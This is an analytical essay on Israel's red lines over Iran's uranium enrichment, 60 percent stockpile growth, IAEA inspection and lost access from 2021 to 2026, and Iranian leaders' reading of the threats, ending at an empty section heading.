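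The dates of the operations don't supply the missing explanation. The first series of killings ended eight months before Netanyahu's UN speech, and none of the operations in the table took place as Iran's stock of gas enriched to 20 percent approached 200 kilograms in 2013. Mossad stole the archive while Iran was keeping to the deal's limits on enrichment. The April 2021 blackout came five days after talks on reviving the deal opened in Vienna. An Iranian official might reasonably have concluded that Israel struck when it had the chance, or when it disliked the diplomacy, regardless of the enrichment level. That conclusion would encourage Iran to improve security but give it little reason to stop enriching at 20 percent.

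Secrecy can also suggest caution. ISSF's *Secret Wars* explains that Carson's book on covert intervention attributes secrecy to fear of escalation, and rivals can interpret it that way. The political scientist Jon Lindsay similarly concludes from Stuxnet that cyberattacks are most attractive "when deterrence is intact", meaning when the attacker has good reason to avoid open war. Each covert success could therefore have made Iran more worried about Mossad but less worried about the Israeli air force, the subject of the public threats.

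## Why did 60 percent enrichment bring no attack for four years?

Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021, and Israel waited until June 2025 to attack. No Israeli leader seems to have publicly promised to attack at 60 percent, so the delay didn't contradict a stated threat. But enriching uranium to 60 percent takes 97 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and Israeli leaders had threatened force over much less. In 2021 Israel wasn't ready for a large attack. American opposition and fear of Hezbollah's rockets then held it back until late 2024. Waiting also harmed Israel less than the growth of the stockpile suggests.

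### How Iran got to 60 percent

Iran kept to the limits of the 2015 deal for a year after Trump left it in May 2018, as inspectors confirmed each quarter. It then began to abandon them, citing two paragraphs of the deal that it read as allowing this once the United States had reimposed sanctions. The Iran Primer's *Timeline* lists Iran passing the 300-kilogram stockpile limit and the 3.67 percent enrichment limit in the summer of 2019, and enriching at Fordow again by November. By September 2020 its breakout time had fallen from 12 months to three or four.

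In December 2020, after the killing of Fakhrizadeh, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to suspend the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The law also set a quota of 120 kilograms of 20 percent enriched uranium a year. By June 2021 Iran said it had made 108 kilograms in five months, so it didn't need to enrich to 60 percent to meet the quota.

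Iran moved to 60 percent enrichment after the sabotage at Natanz on 11 April 2021. Two days later it notified the IAEA of its plan, which the agency reported to its members in *Iran Plans to Enrich Uranium to 60 Percent* (2021). On 17 April inspectors confirmed that production had begun at the Natanz pilot plant, where Iran was feeding uranium enriched to 5 percent into two cascades of advanced centrifuges.

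President Hassan Rouhani called 60 percent enrichment an answer to the sabotage, and Iranian officials said they would use the uranium to make medical isotopes. In 2025 Iran told the IAEA that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not prohibit enrichment to that level and that inspectors were monitoring all of it. The treaty sets no maximum level. Iran had accepted a limit in the 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States left the deal before Iran exceeded that limit.

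The claim of a civilian purpose is much weaker. Britain, France and Germany said in August 2021 that Iran had "no credible civilian need" for uranium enriched to 60 percent, and later IAEA figures support them. By May 2025 Iran had made about 450 kilograms of it, and all but 2 kilograms was gas. Of those 2 kilograms, 1.6 were in targets that Iran had irradiated in the Tehran reactor, and the rest was in scrap. Iran had also told the IAEA in 2018 that it planned to build nuclear propulsion for ships, which can run on highly enriched uranium, but it had no such reactor to fuel.

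The uranium was more useful to Iran as something to trade. Talks to revive the nuclear deal were under way in Vienna, and Zarif had said in February that Iran could reverse all its breaches if the Americans lifted sanctions.

Critics of Trump's withdrawal from the nuclear deal argue that it led to 60 percent enrichment, and the order of events supports them, since Iran kept to 3.67 percent until a year after the withdrawal. His defenders can reply that Iran took its biggest steps, to 20 and then 60 percent, only after he had lost the 2020 election and Tehran could expect less pressure. They are right about the timing, but the killing of Fakhrizadeh and the Natanz sabotage happened in the same few months, so it's hard to attribute much of the escalation to the election.

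### How fast did the stock grow?

The table gives kilograms of uranium, not of gas.

| Date | Uranium at 60 percent (kg) | Significant quantities | Since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 2.4 | 0.1 | Iran starts production |
| March 2022 | 33.2 | 0.8 | Bennett says Iran has crossed "all red lines" |
| May 2022 | 43.1 | 1.0 | Stock passes one bomb's worth |
| February 2023 | 87.5 | 2.1 | Lapid calls for a military threat; Fordow starts making 60 percent; inspectors find particles near 84 percent |
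| May 2023 | 114.1 | 2.7 | Gallant warns Iran against 90 percent |
| September 2023 | 121.6 | 2.9 | Iran slows production |
| November 2023 | 128.3 | 3.1 | Hamas attacks Israel |
| February 2024 | 121.5 | 2.9 | Iran speeds up again but dilutes part of the stock |
| May 2024 | 142.1 | 3.4 | Iran and Israel attack each other openly |
| August 2024 | 164.7 | 4.0 | Israel kills the leader of Hamas in Tehran |
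| October 2024 | 182.3 | 4.4 | Israel kills the leader of Hezbollah |
| February 2025 | 274.8 | 6.6 | Fordow switches to 20 percent feed |
| May 2025 | 408.6 | 9.8 | The United States and Iran open new talks |
| 13 June 2025 | 440.9 | 10.6 | Israel attacks |

All the stockpile figures originally come from the IAEA. The first is taken from Murphy (2021), *Iran Fails to Explain Uranium Traces Found at Several Sites*, and the May 2022 figure from Arab News, *Iran’s enriched uranium stockpile 18 times over 2015 deal limit*. Most of the 2023 figures are from The Iran Primer, and those for February 2024 to February 2025 are from Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*. The figures for March 2022, February 2023 and September 2023 are each the next report's total minus the increase given in that report. The last figure is an IAEA estimate,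 because inspectors stopped work when the attack began.

Iran's stockpile of 60 percent enriched uranium passed one bomb's worth, about 42 kilograms, shortly before the report of May 2022. *U.N. Says Iran Has Enough Uranium to Produce Nuclear Weapon* (Norman, 2022) describes the stockpile as approximately the amount needed. The Iran Primer dates the same milestone to September 2022. Both dates are defensible because the 43.1 kilograms reported in May contained 25.9 kilograms of uranium-235, barely over the IAEA's 25-kilogram threshold, and enriching it to weapons grade would have left some of that in the waste stream.

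Iran came closest to 90 percent in January 2023, when inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7 percent. Uranium at that level would work in a weapon. Iran blamed an unintended fluctuation in the cascades, and by the end of May the agency had no further questions. Inspectors had also measured 63 percent in April 2021, when Iran was aiming for 60. Such particles weigh almost nothing and show only that a cascade briefly exceeded its declared level. Inspectors found no stock of uranium at 84 percent.

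After the end of October 2024, Iran made nearly three fifths of the 60 percent uranium it had on the day of the attack. Albright and colleagues estimate that from December it was making this uranium about seven times as fast at Fordow as before. But it did so mostly by using up its 20 percent uranium, which shrank from 839 kilograms in October to 184 in June. So although Iran had much more uranium within days of weapons grade, the total within weeks of it grew only slightly. The uranium-235 in the two stocks combined rose 9 percent, from about 277 kilograms to about 301.

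Iran was running out of the 20 percent uranium it used to make 60 percent uranium. Albright and colleagues calculated in early March 2025 that Iran could keep up its pace for only about six months from 8 February unless it made more 20 percent uranium. On 12 June, the day before the attack, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it planned to make more at Fordow, in cascades that had been making only 5 percent uranium.

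### Did Israel's line move?

Netanyahu was still prime minister when Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent. The day before, he said beside the visiting American defense secretary that he would never let Iran obtain the nuclear capability to destroy Israel, but he did not specify an enrichment level or an amount of uranium. He lost office in June, and his successor, Naftali Bennett, went to the UN that September.

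Bennett told the UN General Assembly that "all red lines have been crossed," according to the Israeli government's *PM Bennet at the UN GA* (2021). He complained that Iran was enriching uranium to one step short of weapons grade and "getting away with it". Iran Watch's *Prime Minister Naftali Bennett’s Address to the United Nations General Assembly* (2021) includes the 60 percent figure, which is missing from the official text. Bennett promised that Israel would not allow Iran to acquire a nuclear weapon. Cyprus Mail's *Israeli PM Bennett says Iran has crossed nuclear all red lines* (2021) described this as a hint that Israel might act alone, but Bennett did not name any Iranian action that would trigger an attack.

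Bennett was probably too early in saying that Iran had crossed Netanyahu's 2012 red line, which is usually taken to mean 250 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, containing 169 kilograms of uranium. Iran had made 62.8 kilograms of uranium at that level by May 2021 and held about 182 kilograms by March 2022. If the stockpile grew steadily, it was near 120 kilograms when Bennett spoke. Iran therefore crossed the most famous Israeli red line some months after he said it had, and nobody in his government seems to have treated the crossing as significant.

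Defense Minister Benny Gantz sounded more relaxed. He told Foreign Policy in September 2021 that he would accept the American attempt to put Iran's program "back in a box". Rudaw's *Iran's nuclear program has crossed 'all red lines'* reports that some Israeli experts saw this as a change of policy. Gantz also wanted the Americans to have a serious alternative ready if the talks failed.

Yair Lapid, who replaced Bennett as prime minister in July 2022, told the UN that September that the world should respond with force if Iran advanced its nuclear program. Iran did so two months later, when it began enriching uranium to 60 percent at Fordow. Lapid's threat was so broad that almost anything Iran did would have met its terms, and he wanted the world to carry it out.

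Yoav Gallant, defense minister in Netanyahu's next government, was the first to give a clear number. In Athens in May 2023, he said that enriching to 90 percent would be a grave mistake and could "ignite the region". He also said Iran had enough uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent for five bombs, which fits the IAEA's figures if you allow for losses.

By warning Iran against enriching to 90 percent after it had produced 60 percent uranium for two years, Gallant implicitly accepted 60. His red line, like Netanyahu's in 2012, had a gap. Gallant's limited the enrichment level but not the quantity, and Iran then nearly quadrupled its stock of 60 percent uranium without crossing it.

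In 2012 Netanyahu insisted on a red line at enrichment, and by 2023 his own defense minister had moved that line to the last step of enrichment. Israel's defenders can say that the real line was always an Iranian nuclear weapon, so 60 percent was a warning sign rather than a reason to attack. This fairly describes the speeches from 2021 on, when Bennett, Lapid, Gallant and Netanyahu all said that Iran must not get a nuclear weapon, but it doesn't fit Netanyahu's position in 2012.

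Iran still had no known stock of uranium enriched above 60 percent when Israel attacked. It had stayed below Gallant's red line, the last enrichment level an Israeli minister had announced as a limit, but Netanyahu justified the attack by the size of the stock and by steps toward weaponization, neither of which that line covered.

### Was Israel ready to attack?

Bennett said there was a "gap" between Netanyahu's rhetoric on Iran and reality. That November he added that Israel had in effect gone to sleep after the 2015 deal. Bennett had an interest in blaming Netanyahu, whom he had just replaced and who now led the opposition. Netanyahu could also answer that Iran was keeping to the deal from 2016 to 2019, so the air force had more reason to spend its time on other threats.

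Even before Bennett took office, the army had begun to act as if its plans for striking Iran were inadequate. Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff, said in January 2021 that he had ordered additional ones. In October Israeli television reported a budget of 5 billion shekels, about $1.5 billion, to prepare for a possible attack. A senior Israeli security official told The New York Times in December that Israel needed at least two years to prepare an attack that would do significant damage, though it could carry out a smaller one sooner. The same month, the incoming air force commander, Tomer Bar, told an Israeli newspaper that he could strike successfully the next day if he had to. The two-year estimate is more believable, because commanders don't usually tell an enemy that they aren't ready.

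In mid-2022 Israeli aircraft practiced long flights, aerial refueling and strikes on distant targets over the Mediterranean as part of a month-long drill called Chariots of Fire. In January 2023 Israel and the United States held Juniper Oak, their largest joint exercise until then, with more than 140 aircraft. Gantz had told new pilots in December 2022 that they might attack Iran's nuclear sites in two or three years, and Israel did attack two and a half years later.

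Israel also ordered four new American refueling aircraft in 2022. None had arrived by June 2025, when Israel attacked using its old tankers. The preparations mattered, but at least the new tankers were not essential.

Lack of readiness therefore explains the delay well in 2021 and 2022 but poorly after that. Two years from December 2021 was December 2023, when Iran held about three bombs' worth of 60 percent uranium. By then Israel was fighting in Gaza, and it did not attack Iran for another year and a half.

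### What else held Israel back?

At first, American talks with Iran gave Israel a reason to wait. Israel would have had to bomb Iran while its main ally was negotiating in Vienna, and Gantz had said he could accept the result. The Vienna talks stalled in September 2022. Quieter contacts in 2023 led to a prisoner exchange, and at about the same time Iran slowed its production of 60 percent uranium. It made 7.5 kilograms between June and August, compared with more than 50 in the first half of the year, and the stock was the same size in February 2024 as in September 2023. This was some evidence that diplomacy could contain the program.

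But in June 2025 Israel attacked two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again, so talks alone didn't stop Israel. The difference was that Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden, whose administration opposed an attack. Trump knew of this one in advance and didn't prevent it.

Fear of Hezbollah's rockets fits the timing even better. Israeli ministers worried about some 50,000 of them in 2011, and by 2023 common estimates were about 150,000. Israel broke much of Hezbollah's strength in the autumn of 2024 and attacked Iran the following June, and Hezbollah stayed out of that war. It's difficult to prove that this fear was decisive, since no Israeli leader would have advertised it at the time. Still, no other obstacle as large and long-standing had disappeared so soon before the attack.

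Doubt about whether Israel could destroy Fordow explains less of the delay than it seems to. Until November 2022 Iran made all its 60 percent uranium above ground at the Natanz pilot plant, where Israel could have hit the production lines with ordinary bombs. Israel destroyed that part of the plant in June 2025. Fordow was a reason for restraint even before November 2022, because Iran was already making 20 percent uranium there, under a mountain, and could have resumed 60 percent production there after an attack. By May 2025 Fordow had produced about 65 percent of all Iran's 60 percent uranium. Yet Israel went to war without a sure means of destroying Fordow, and American bombers hit it nine days later. Israeli leaders may have counted on the Americans joining in. If so, they had reason to wait because of Fordow until there was a president who might help, which also fits the argument about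 Washington.

### Could Israel afford to wait?

Some Israelis may also have judged that 60 percent was bad but tolerable, and estimates of breakout time support that judgment better than the speeches do. In May 2022 the Arms Control Association estimated that Iran could turn its 60 percent uranium into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in under ten days. In March 2025, when Iran had more than six times as much, Albright and colleagues put the time at less than a week. Israel had lost only a few days of warning in nearly three years. With so little left to lose, a government that would need months to prepare an attack would give up little more warning by taking them. Israel's remaining warning then depended mostly on detecting weaponization, which its stated reasons for attacking eventually focused on.

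By waiting, Israel did lose a limit on the number of bombs Iran could make. Allison guessed in 2012 that a state would want material for about six bombs before it risked an attack. There is no sign that Israeli planners used his number, but Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium passed that amount, about 250 kilograms, between October 2024 and February 2025. In the same months, the rockets in Lebanon and the opposition in Washington were ceasing to be good reasons to hold off.

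## How did inspectors' reports serve as the measure of the red lines?

A red line on enrichment only works if someone measures the uranium, and in Iran the IAEA did this. Israel, Iran and the United States all used its figures, so for years they argued mostly about what the stockpile meant rather than how large it was. The inspectors knew far less about spare centrifuges, hidden sites and bomb design. Since June 2025 they have also not been able to say where the uranium is.

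### How the agency arrives at a figure

Iran declares what nuclear material it holds, and IAEA inspectors check the declarations. Enriched uranium flows into cylinders at the plants, and when operators detach a cylinder of 60 percent uranium, inspectors measure its contents. By May 2025 the IAEA had verified all 668 kilograms of gas Iran had enriched to 60 percent since April 2021. For most lower enrichment levels, the agency reported Iran's estimates of recent production and checked the material after it left the centrifuges.

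Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras show whether anyone has moved it. Inspectors also wipe dust from walls and equipment so that laboratories can test it for uranium particles. These environmental samples can expose an activity or an enrichment level that Iran hasn't declared, but they can't show how much uranium was involved.

The inspectors' quarterly figure is a running total. In February 2025 Iran had 274.8 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. By mid-May its plants had added 125.4 kilograms. Another 8.3 kilograms came from uranium enriched to about 5 percent that had ended up in a cylinder with more highly enriched leftovers. The uranium in that cylinder was enriched to somewhere between 20 and 60 percent, so the agency counted it as "up to 60 percent". Allowing for rounding, this brought the total to 408.6 kilograms, which newspapers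 reported as 60 percent uranium.

The IAEA sends the report to its 35-nation board of governors and to the UN Security Council. It is confidential until the board releases it, which took 11 days for the report of 31 May 2025, but journalists usually see it on the day it goes out. EghtesadOnline (2025) had published Iran's public reply to the May report by 11:04 that night. The Iranian news site Tabnak printed what it presents as the full text of the November 2026 report in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

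### Why a shared number made a line workable

The IAEA's figures let Israel cite the size of Iran's uranium stock without revealing its own sources. Iran could have denied a count made by Israeli spies, and Washington would have had to take Israel's word for it. Iran could also use the figures to prove restraint, as it did in 2013 when its published stock of 20 percent enriched gas leveled off below 200 kilograms. Both sides were still using the agency's reports in 2025. Netanyahu's claim that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs matched the agency's figure, while Iran defended its 60 percent stock by pointing out that inspectors were monitoring it.

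In 2013, people who agreed on the inspectors' numbers could still disagree about whether Iran had crossed Netanyahu's red line, because he hadn't specified what counted as crossing it in the units the inspectors used.

Netanyahu based his 2012 red line on enrichment partly because the enrichment plants were what Israel could "definitely see and credibly target". This was sensible, but it meant that the red line covered the activity that was easiest to measure and left out much of what would make Iran dangerous.

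### What the reports could not show

The largest gap in the inspectors' reports was weaponization. The 2015 deal banned certain work that could help design a nuclear explosive, but the IAEA's table for May 2025 lists its last check on that commitment as February 2021. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said he had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* similarly reports that before the war the agency had "no indication" of a "systematic programme". This is only modest evidence against Netanyahu's claim that Iran was weaponizing its uranium, because inspectors had gone four years without the access they needed to look for such work.

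Undeclared sites were almost as hard. On 31 May 2025 the agency also issued an assessment, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), of three places that Iran had never declared: Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. It concluded that they had belonged to a structured, undeclared nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. So the finding came some twenty years after the work. Iran had kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018, and inspectors still didn't know where it had gone. (Iran told the agency that sabotage or a "malicious act" had contaminated the sites.)

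The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, according to a report it published in September 2025. By early 2025 Iran could have turned uranium enriched to 60 percent into enough weapons-grade material for one bomb in less than a week. The agency made up for this by visiting far more often than its target required. Inspections in Iran were near-daily before June 2025, according to *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. Even so, the last visit to the main Natanz plant before the attack was on 27 May, 17 days earlier.

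Inspectors could not measure whether Iran had decided to build a bomb. You would expect a growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent both from a government preparing to build one and from a government that wants something valuable to trade.

### How the inspectors lost track of the centrifuges

The IAEA lost access to Iran's nuclear program in stages. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the extra monitoring in the 2015 deal. Inspectors could still visit declared plants and count the uranium there, but they lost daily access on request to Natanz and Fordow. They could no longer check how many centrifuge parts Iran was making, how many finished centrifuges it had in storage, or how much uranium ore concentrate it was producing. They also lost the right to visit places Iran hadn't declared as nuclear sites.

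In June 2022 Iran removed all the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal, including devices that measured enrichment levels as the gas flowed. The agency then lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where equipment and material are and what has happened to them. In May 2025 it wrote that it would never be able to restore that record for centrifuges and uranium ore concentrate. Even if Iran let the inspectors back in and showed them every centrifuge it admitted to having, they couldn't be sure it had made no others.

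Shortly before the attack, inspectors knew that Iran had 125 full-sized cascades, with more than 20,000 centrifuges, installed at its three declared enrichment plants. They didn't know how many more centrifuges it had in storage. A few hundred uncounted centrifuges would be of little use to a country starting from natural uranium, but uranium at 60 percent needs very little further enrichment work to reach weapons grade. The uncounted centrifuges therefore became more dangerous as Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew, and a red line defined by kilograms or percentages did not account for that danger.

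Iran had also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, a rule that requires early notice of planned nuclear facilities. Grossi told the board on 9 June that this had significantly reduced the agency's ability to judge whether the program was entirely peaceful (IAEA, 2025). Three days later Iran announced a new enrichment plant.

### The board's finding and the visit that never happened

On 12 June 2025 the board found that Iran was not complying with the treaty-based safeguards agreement under which inspectors check its nuclear material. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained and two didn't vote, DW reported, which leaves 19 in favor.

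The resolution's text, published by the IAEA, bases the finding of a breach on Iran's failure since 2019 to explain undeclared material and activities at undeclared places. The board called Iran's highly enriched (60 percent) uranium a serious concern, but didn't find that making it broke the agreement. It also said that the agency couldn't verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons, but didn't find that Iran had done so. The board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council and expressed support for the talks between Iran and the United States.

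Iran called the resolution political. In a letter to the IAEA the same day, it said that it "intends to establish" an Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant at the site of its nuclear fuel company, and that inspectors could examine the design information there. The agency replied at once that it would come on 13 June, but canceled the visit after Israel attacked that day.

Nobody outside Iran can say whether the inspectors would have found an empty hall or a row of centrifuges ready to run. Either way, the visit would have given the agency the plant's exact location and a look at its equipment, neither of which it has ever had.

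### Did the inspectors serve the attackers?

Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. The timing helps Iran's case, since Israel attacked the day after the IAEA board's finding and then cited the agency's work to justify itself. The Business Times notes that military action followed IAEA findings in both 2025 and February 2026.

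Iran also suspects that the inspectors' data helps its enemies choose targets. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the Iranian news agency ABNA, argues that Washington has access to this data and that nothing guarantees it won't use the data to plan strikes. An incident at Fordow has fed the suspicion. After an inspection on 14 May 2025, inspectors took some pages describing the plant's interior to Vienna instead of leaving them at the site. The agency returned the pages on 26 May, called their removal an oversight and said they contained nothing that compromised Fordow's security. Iran later barred the two inspectors involved.

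None of this shows that the agency passed targets to Israel or wanted an attack. On 13 June Grossi told the board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. He had also declined to support the claim that would have helped Israel most, that Iran was running an organized weapons program. But even if no one acted in bad faith, Iran has a reasonable point that a report with enough detail to enforce a red line on enrichment also shows where the enrichment happens. The May report, for example, identifies the hall at Fordow that was making 60 percent uranium and gives the number of centrifuges in use there.

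In November 2026 the US State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran replied that the offer might tempt inspectors to spy, and Rafael Grossi promised efforts to protect confidential information. According to Infobae's *El régimen de Irán volvió a amenazar a Rafael Grossi* (2026), Mohammad Reza Naghdi, an adviser to the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, called Grossi an Israeli and said he would "get what he deserves".

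### The number that stopped moving

The agency halted its inspections when the attack began in June 2025. On the first day of the war, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials. Grossi answered that Iran had to declare any transfer. By the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. By September the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the uranium, as it had earlier with the centrifuges.

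Grossi and Araghchi reached an agreement in Cairo that month that briefly restored some inspections. *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, an Associated Press report published by Castanet, lists visits to the Bushehr power plant, the Tehran reactor and three other sites in the capital, none of which the war had damaged. Iran stopped carrying out the agreement after the UN reimposed sanctions at the end of September. It formally canceled the agreement in November, when the board passed another resolution (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*), and war followed in February 2026.

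On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. It was the first referral in twenty years. It will probably change little, because Russia and China voted against it and can veto any council action. Iran's ambassador told the board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany said in November that no technical obstacle remained, citing Grossi.

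Grossi's report of 13 November 2026 puts the unverified stock at 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms at lower levels. The total, 9,040.5 kilograms, is exactly the agency's estimate of Iran's enriched uranium gas on 13 June 2025. The latest figure therefore repeats a 17-month-old estimate and is not a new measurement, although there have since been two bombing campaigns and an unknown number of journeys by truck.

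The agency has clues about where the uranium went. Grossi said in March 2026 that he believed a significant amount was in the tunnels at Isfahan, and The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. Diplomats think the enrichment plant that Iran declared in June 2025 is in the same tunnels, but the agency wrote in November that it doesn't know the plant's "exact location" or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The only inspection the report listed was at Bushehr, from 12 to 15 September. JNS's *Iran* reports that on 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency couldn't demand access to the bombed sites unless it first condemned the strikes.

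Defenders of the strikes can reply that inspectors' counts matter less when the enrichment plants are in ruins, and that satellites would show Iran rebuilding them. That is a fair answer about a large new plant like Natanz, but it is much less reassuring about uranium already enriched to 60 percent, which a small hidden plant could enrich to weapons grade using centrifuges that nobody has counted since 2021.

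By attacking Iran in 2025, Israel and the United States lost the means of telling whether Iran crosses their next red line. If an Israeli leader now forbade Iran to hold more than 500 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, neither country could cite an inspector's figure to show whether Iran had exceeded the limit. Heinz Gärtner, a political scientist in Vienna, warns in Sky News Arabia's *إيران أمام اختبار التفتيش.. ومصير اليورانيوم المخصب مجهول* that Israel or the United States might therefore attack on suspicion. He adds that the inspectors' presence didn't prevent the 2025 attacks, which makes it harder to persuade Iran that letting them back in would keep it safe.

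## How did Iran's leaders read the threats?

Iranian leaders believed that Israel might bomb their nuclear sites, and they put plants underground partly for that reason. But they misjudged the timing of the June 2025 attack. They had planned for an attack if talks with Washington failed, but Israel attacked two days before the next round of talks.

That is the most likely reading, but the evidence is thin. Iran has not opened any archives, and an air strike in February 2026 killed Khamenei, who made the decisions. The remaining sources are speeches, articles by former officials, anonymous interviews, and the record of what Iran built and didn't build. The speeches are the least useful, because a leader will warn the enemy against attacking whether or not he is frightened.

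### What Iranian officials said

Days before Netanyahu drew his line at the UN in September 2012, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad told reporters in New York that Iran did not take Israel's threats seriously. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' missile force, said that Iran might strike first if it saw Israel making final preparations, and that he couldn't imagine Israel starting a war without American support. In March 2013 Khamenei said Israel's leaders knew that Iran would raze Tel Aviv and Haifa if they attacked.

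Hajizadeh's remark about America is the most informative of these, because if Israel wouldn't go to war alone, Iran could judge the danger by watching Washington.

Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi still sounded defiant in October 2026, after two bombing campaigns. Weiss (2026) reported in *Iranian lawmaker urges authorization of nuclear weapons if US attacks Iran* that when Trump suggested further strikes, Araghchi wrote, "Want to try your luck again? Be our guest". That same month, Sharifi reported in *With War In Limbo, Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb* American and Israeli claims that Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, under an estimated 80 to 100 meters of granite. If the claims are true, Iran was more worried about American bombs than Araghchi's reply suggested.

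On 29 November 2026, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that Iran had built some of its plants underground because of nearly three decades of US and Israeli threats and attacks, not to conceal them, according to the Tehran Times article *IAEA cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn attacks on nuclear sites*. He was defending his refusal to admit inspectors, so he had a reason to stress the danger. His denial of secrecy is also hard to accept for Fordow, which Iran didn't disclose until 2009. But secrecy alone would hardly have required building Fordow inside a mountain, which suggests that Iran also wanted to protect it from attack.

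### What Iran gained by staying near a bomb

Outsiders often describe Iran's policy as a threshold strategy, which means staying close to a bomb without building one, to gain bargaining power or deterrence at lower risk. Iranian officials don't use the term, because their stated position is that the program is civilian. A state at the threshold can trade away its progress, as Iran did for sanctions relief in 2015. It can also warn its enemies that it will finish the bomb if they attack.

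These two uses conflict. Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023), a study of how states bargain with the ability to build a bomb, argues that to succeed, a state must be far enough along that others believe it could build one, but not so far that nobody believes its promise to stop. Iran was probably near that stage in 2013, when it could give up its 20 percent enriched gas within months and inspectors could check. By June 2025 it had about ten bombs' worth of uranium enriched to 60 percent and an unknown number of centrifuges in storage, so even a sincere promise to stop would have been difficult to verify.

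Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) offers one possible explanation for why Iran did not go further. In its category of "hard hedging", a state prepares the pieces of a weapons program but holds back from the final decision because its leaders can't agree on it. Sharifi reports that Davud Modarresian, a conservative Iranian commentator who wants a bomb, similarly blames "indecision and lack of unified political will" in his own government.

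Iran's leaders also seem to have feared an attack, mostly from America. Iran halted its weapons work in 2003, the year American troops invaded neighboring Iraq, and Barak later attributed Khamenei's restraint to fear of an American response. In March 2025 Khamenei reportedly dropped his opposition to new talks after advisers warned him that the economic crisis and war with the United States could bring down the government. Israeli threats may have worried him chiefly because Israel could start a war that America would then join.

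Iran's official explanation is religious. Khamenei issued a fatwa, or religious ruling, against nuclear weapons, but people disagree about what it forbids. In August 2005 Iran told an emergency IAEA meeting that Islam prohibited producing, stockpiling and using nuclear weapons, according to Israel National News' *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?*. Lawmakers who want a bomb cite a 2010 ruling, which they read as banning only the use of such weapons. A hostile Newsweek opinion article, *Iran’s ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits* (Isfahani, 2026), also calls the ruling a narrow ban on use, which Iran "falsely sold" as a prohibition of the bomb.

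The exact wording of Khamenei's ruling matters less than the fact that he wrote it. He could have revised it, so it is better evidence of what he had decided than of any constraint on him. Still, Iran had cited the ruling abroad for twenty years, which must have made a reversal more awkward.

In 2024 officials began to attach conditions to this restraint. That April, days after Iran's first direct missile attack on Israel, Ahmad Haghtalab, the general responsible for guarding nuclear sites, said Iran might review its doctrine if Israel threatened to attack those sites to pressure it. Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said the same year that Tehran "might review our nuclear doctrine" if it felt its existence was threatened. In April 2025 another adviser, Ali Larijani, warned that an American or Israeli attack could force Iran to build nuclear weapons despite the religious ban.

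Iran's leaders presumably threatened to build a nuclear weapon if attacked because they thought an attack was possible and wanted to deter it. But making a weapon would have taken months, and perhaps a year, so Iran could have carried out the threat only long after an attack, using whatever had survived. Burying the plants protected them and made the threat more believable. The leaders were also telling Israel that Iran's restraint was conditional, which is risky when a government is considering whether to strike first.

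### Did Iran act as if it believed the threats?

Apart from the digging, the best signs of caution are that Iran kept its 20 percent gas below 200 kilograms in 2013, by converting some of it, and never produced a known stock at 90 percent. Both are weaker evidence than they look, because the conversion began before Netanyahu's speech and Iran would have gained little by going to 90 percent once it had plenty of uranium at 60, so Khamenei could have stopped there without fearing anyone.

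Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in 2021 and kept adding to its stockpile, which suggests its leaders were confident that Israel would not attack. They are unlikely to have done this for a better bargaining position if they had expected Israeli airstrikes in response. They had some reason for confidence, since Israel had not openly attacked the nuclear sites after Bennett complained in 2021 that Iran had crossed red lines.

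Iran may have believed some threats and discounted others, staying below the red lines that Netanyahu and Gallant drew and treating whatever they hadn't ruled out as safe.

Iran's enrichment record also fits a government that ignored Israel's red line and cared only about the American one, which was a nuclear weapon. Iran stayed below both, so its enrichment figures don't show whether Israel's line influenced its leaders.

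### The days before 13 June 2025

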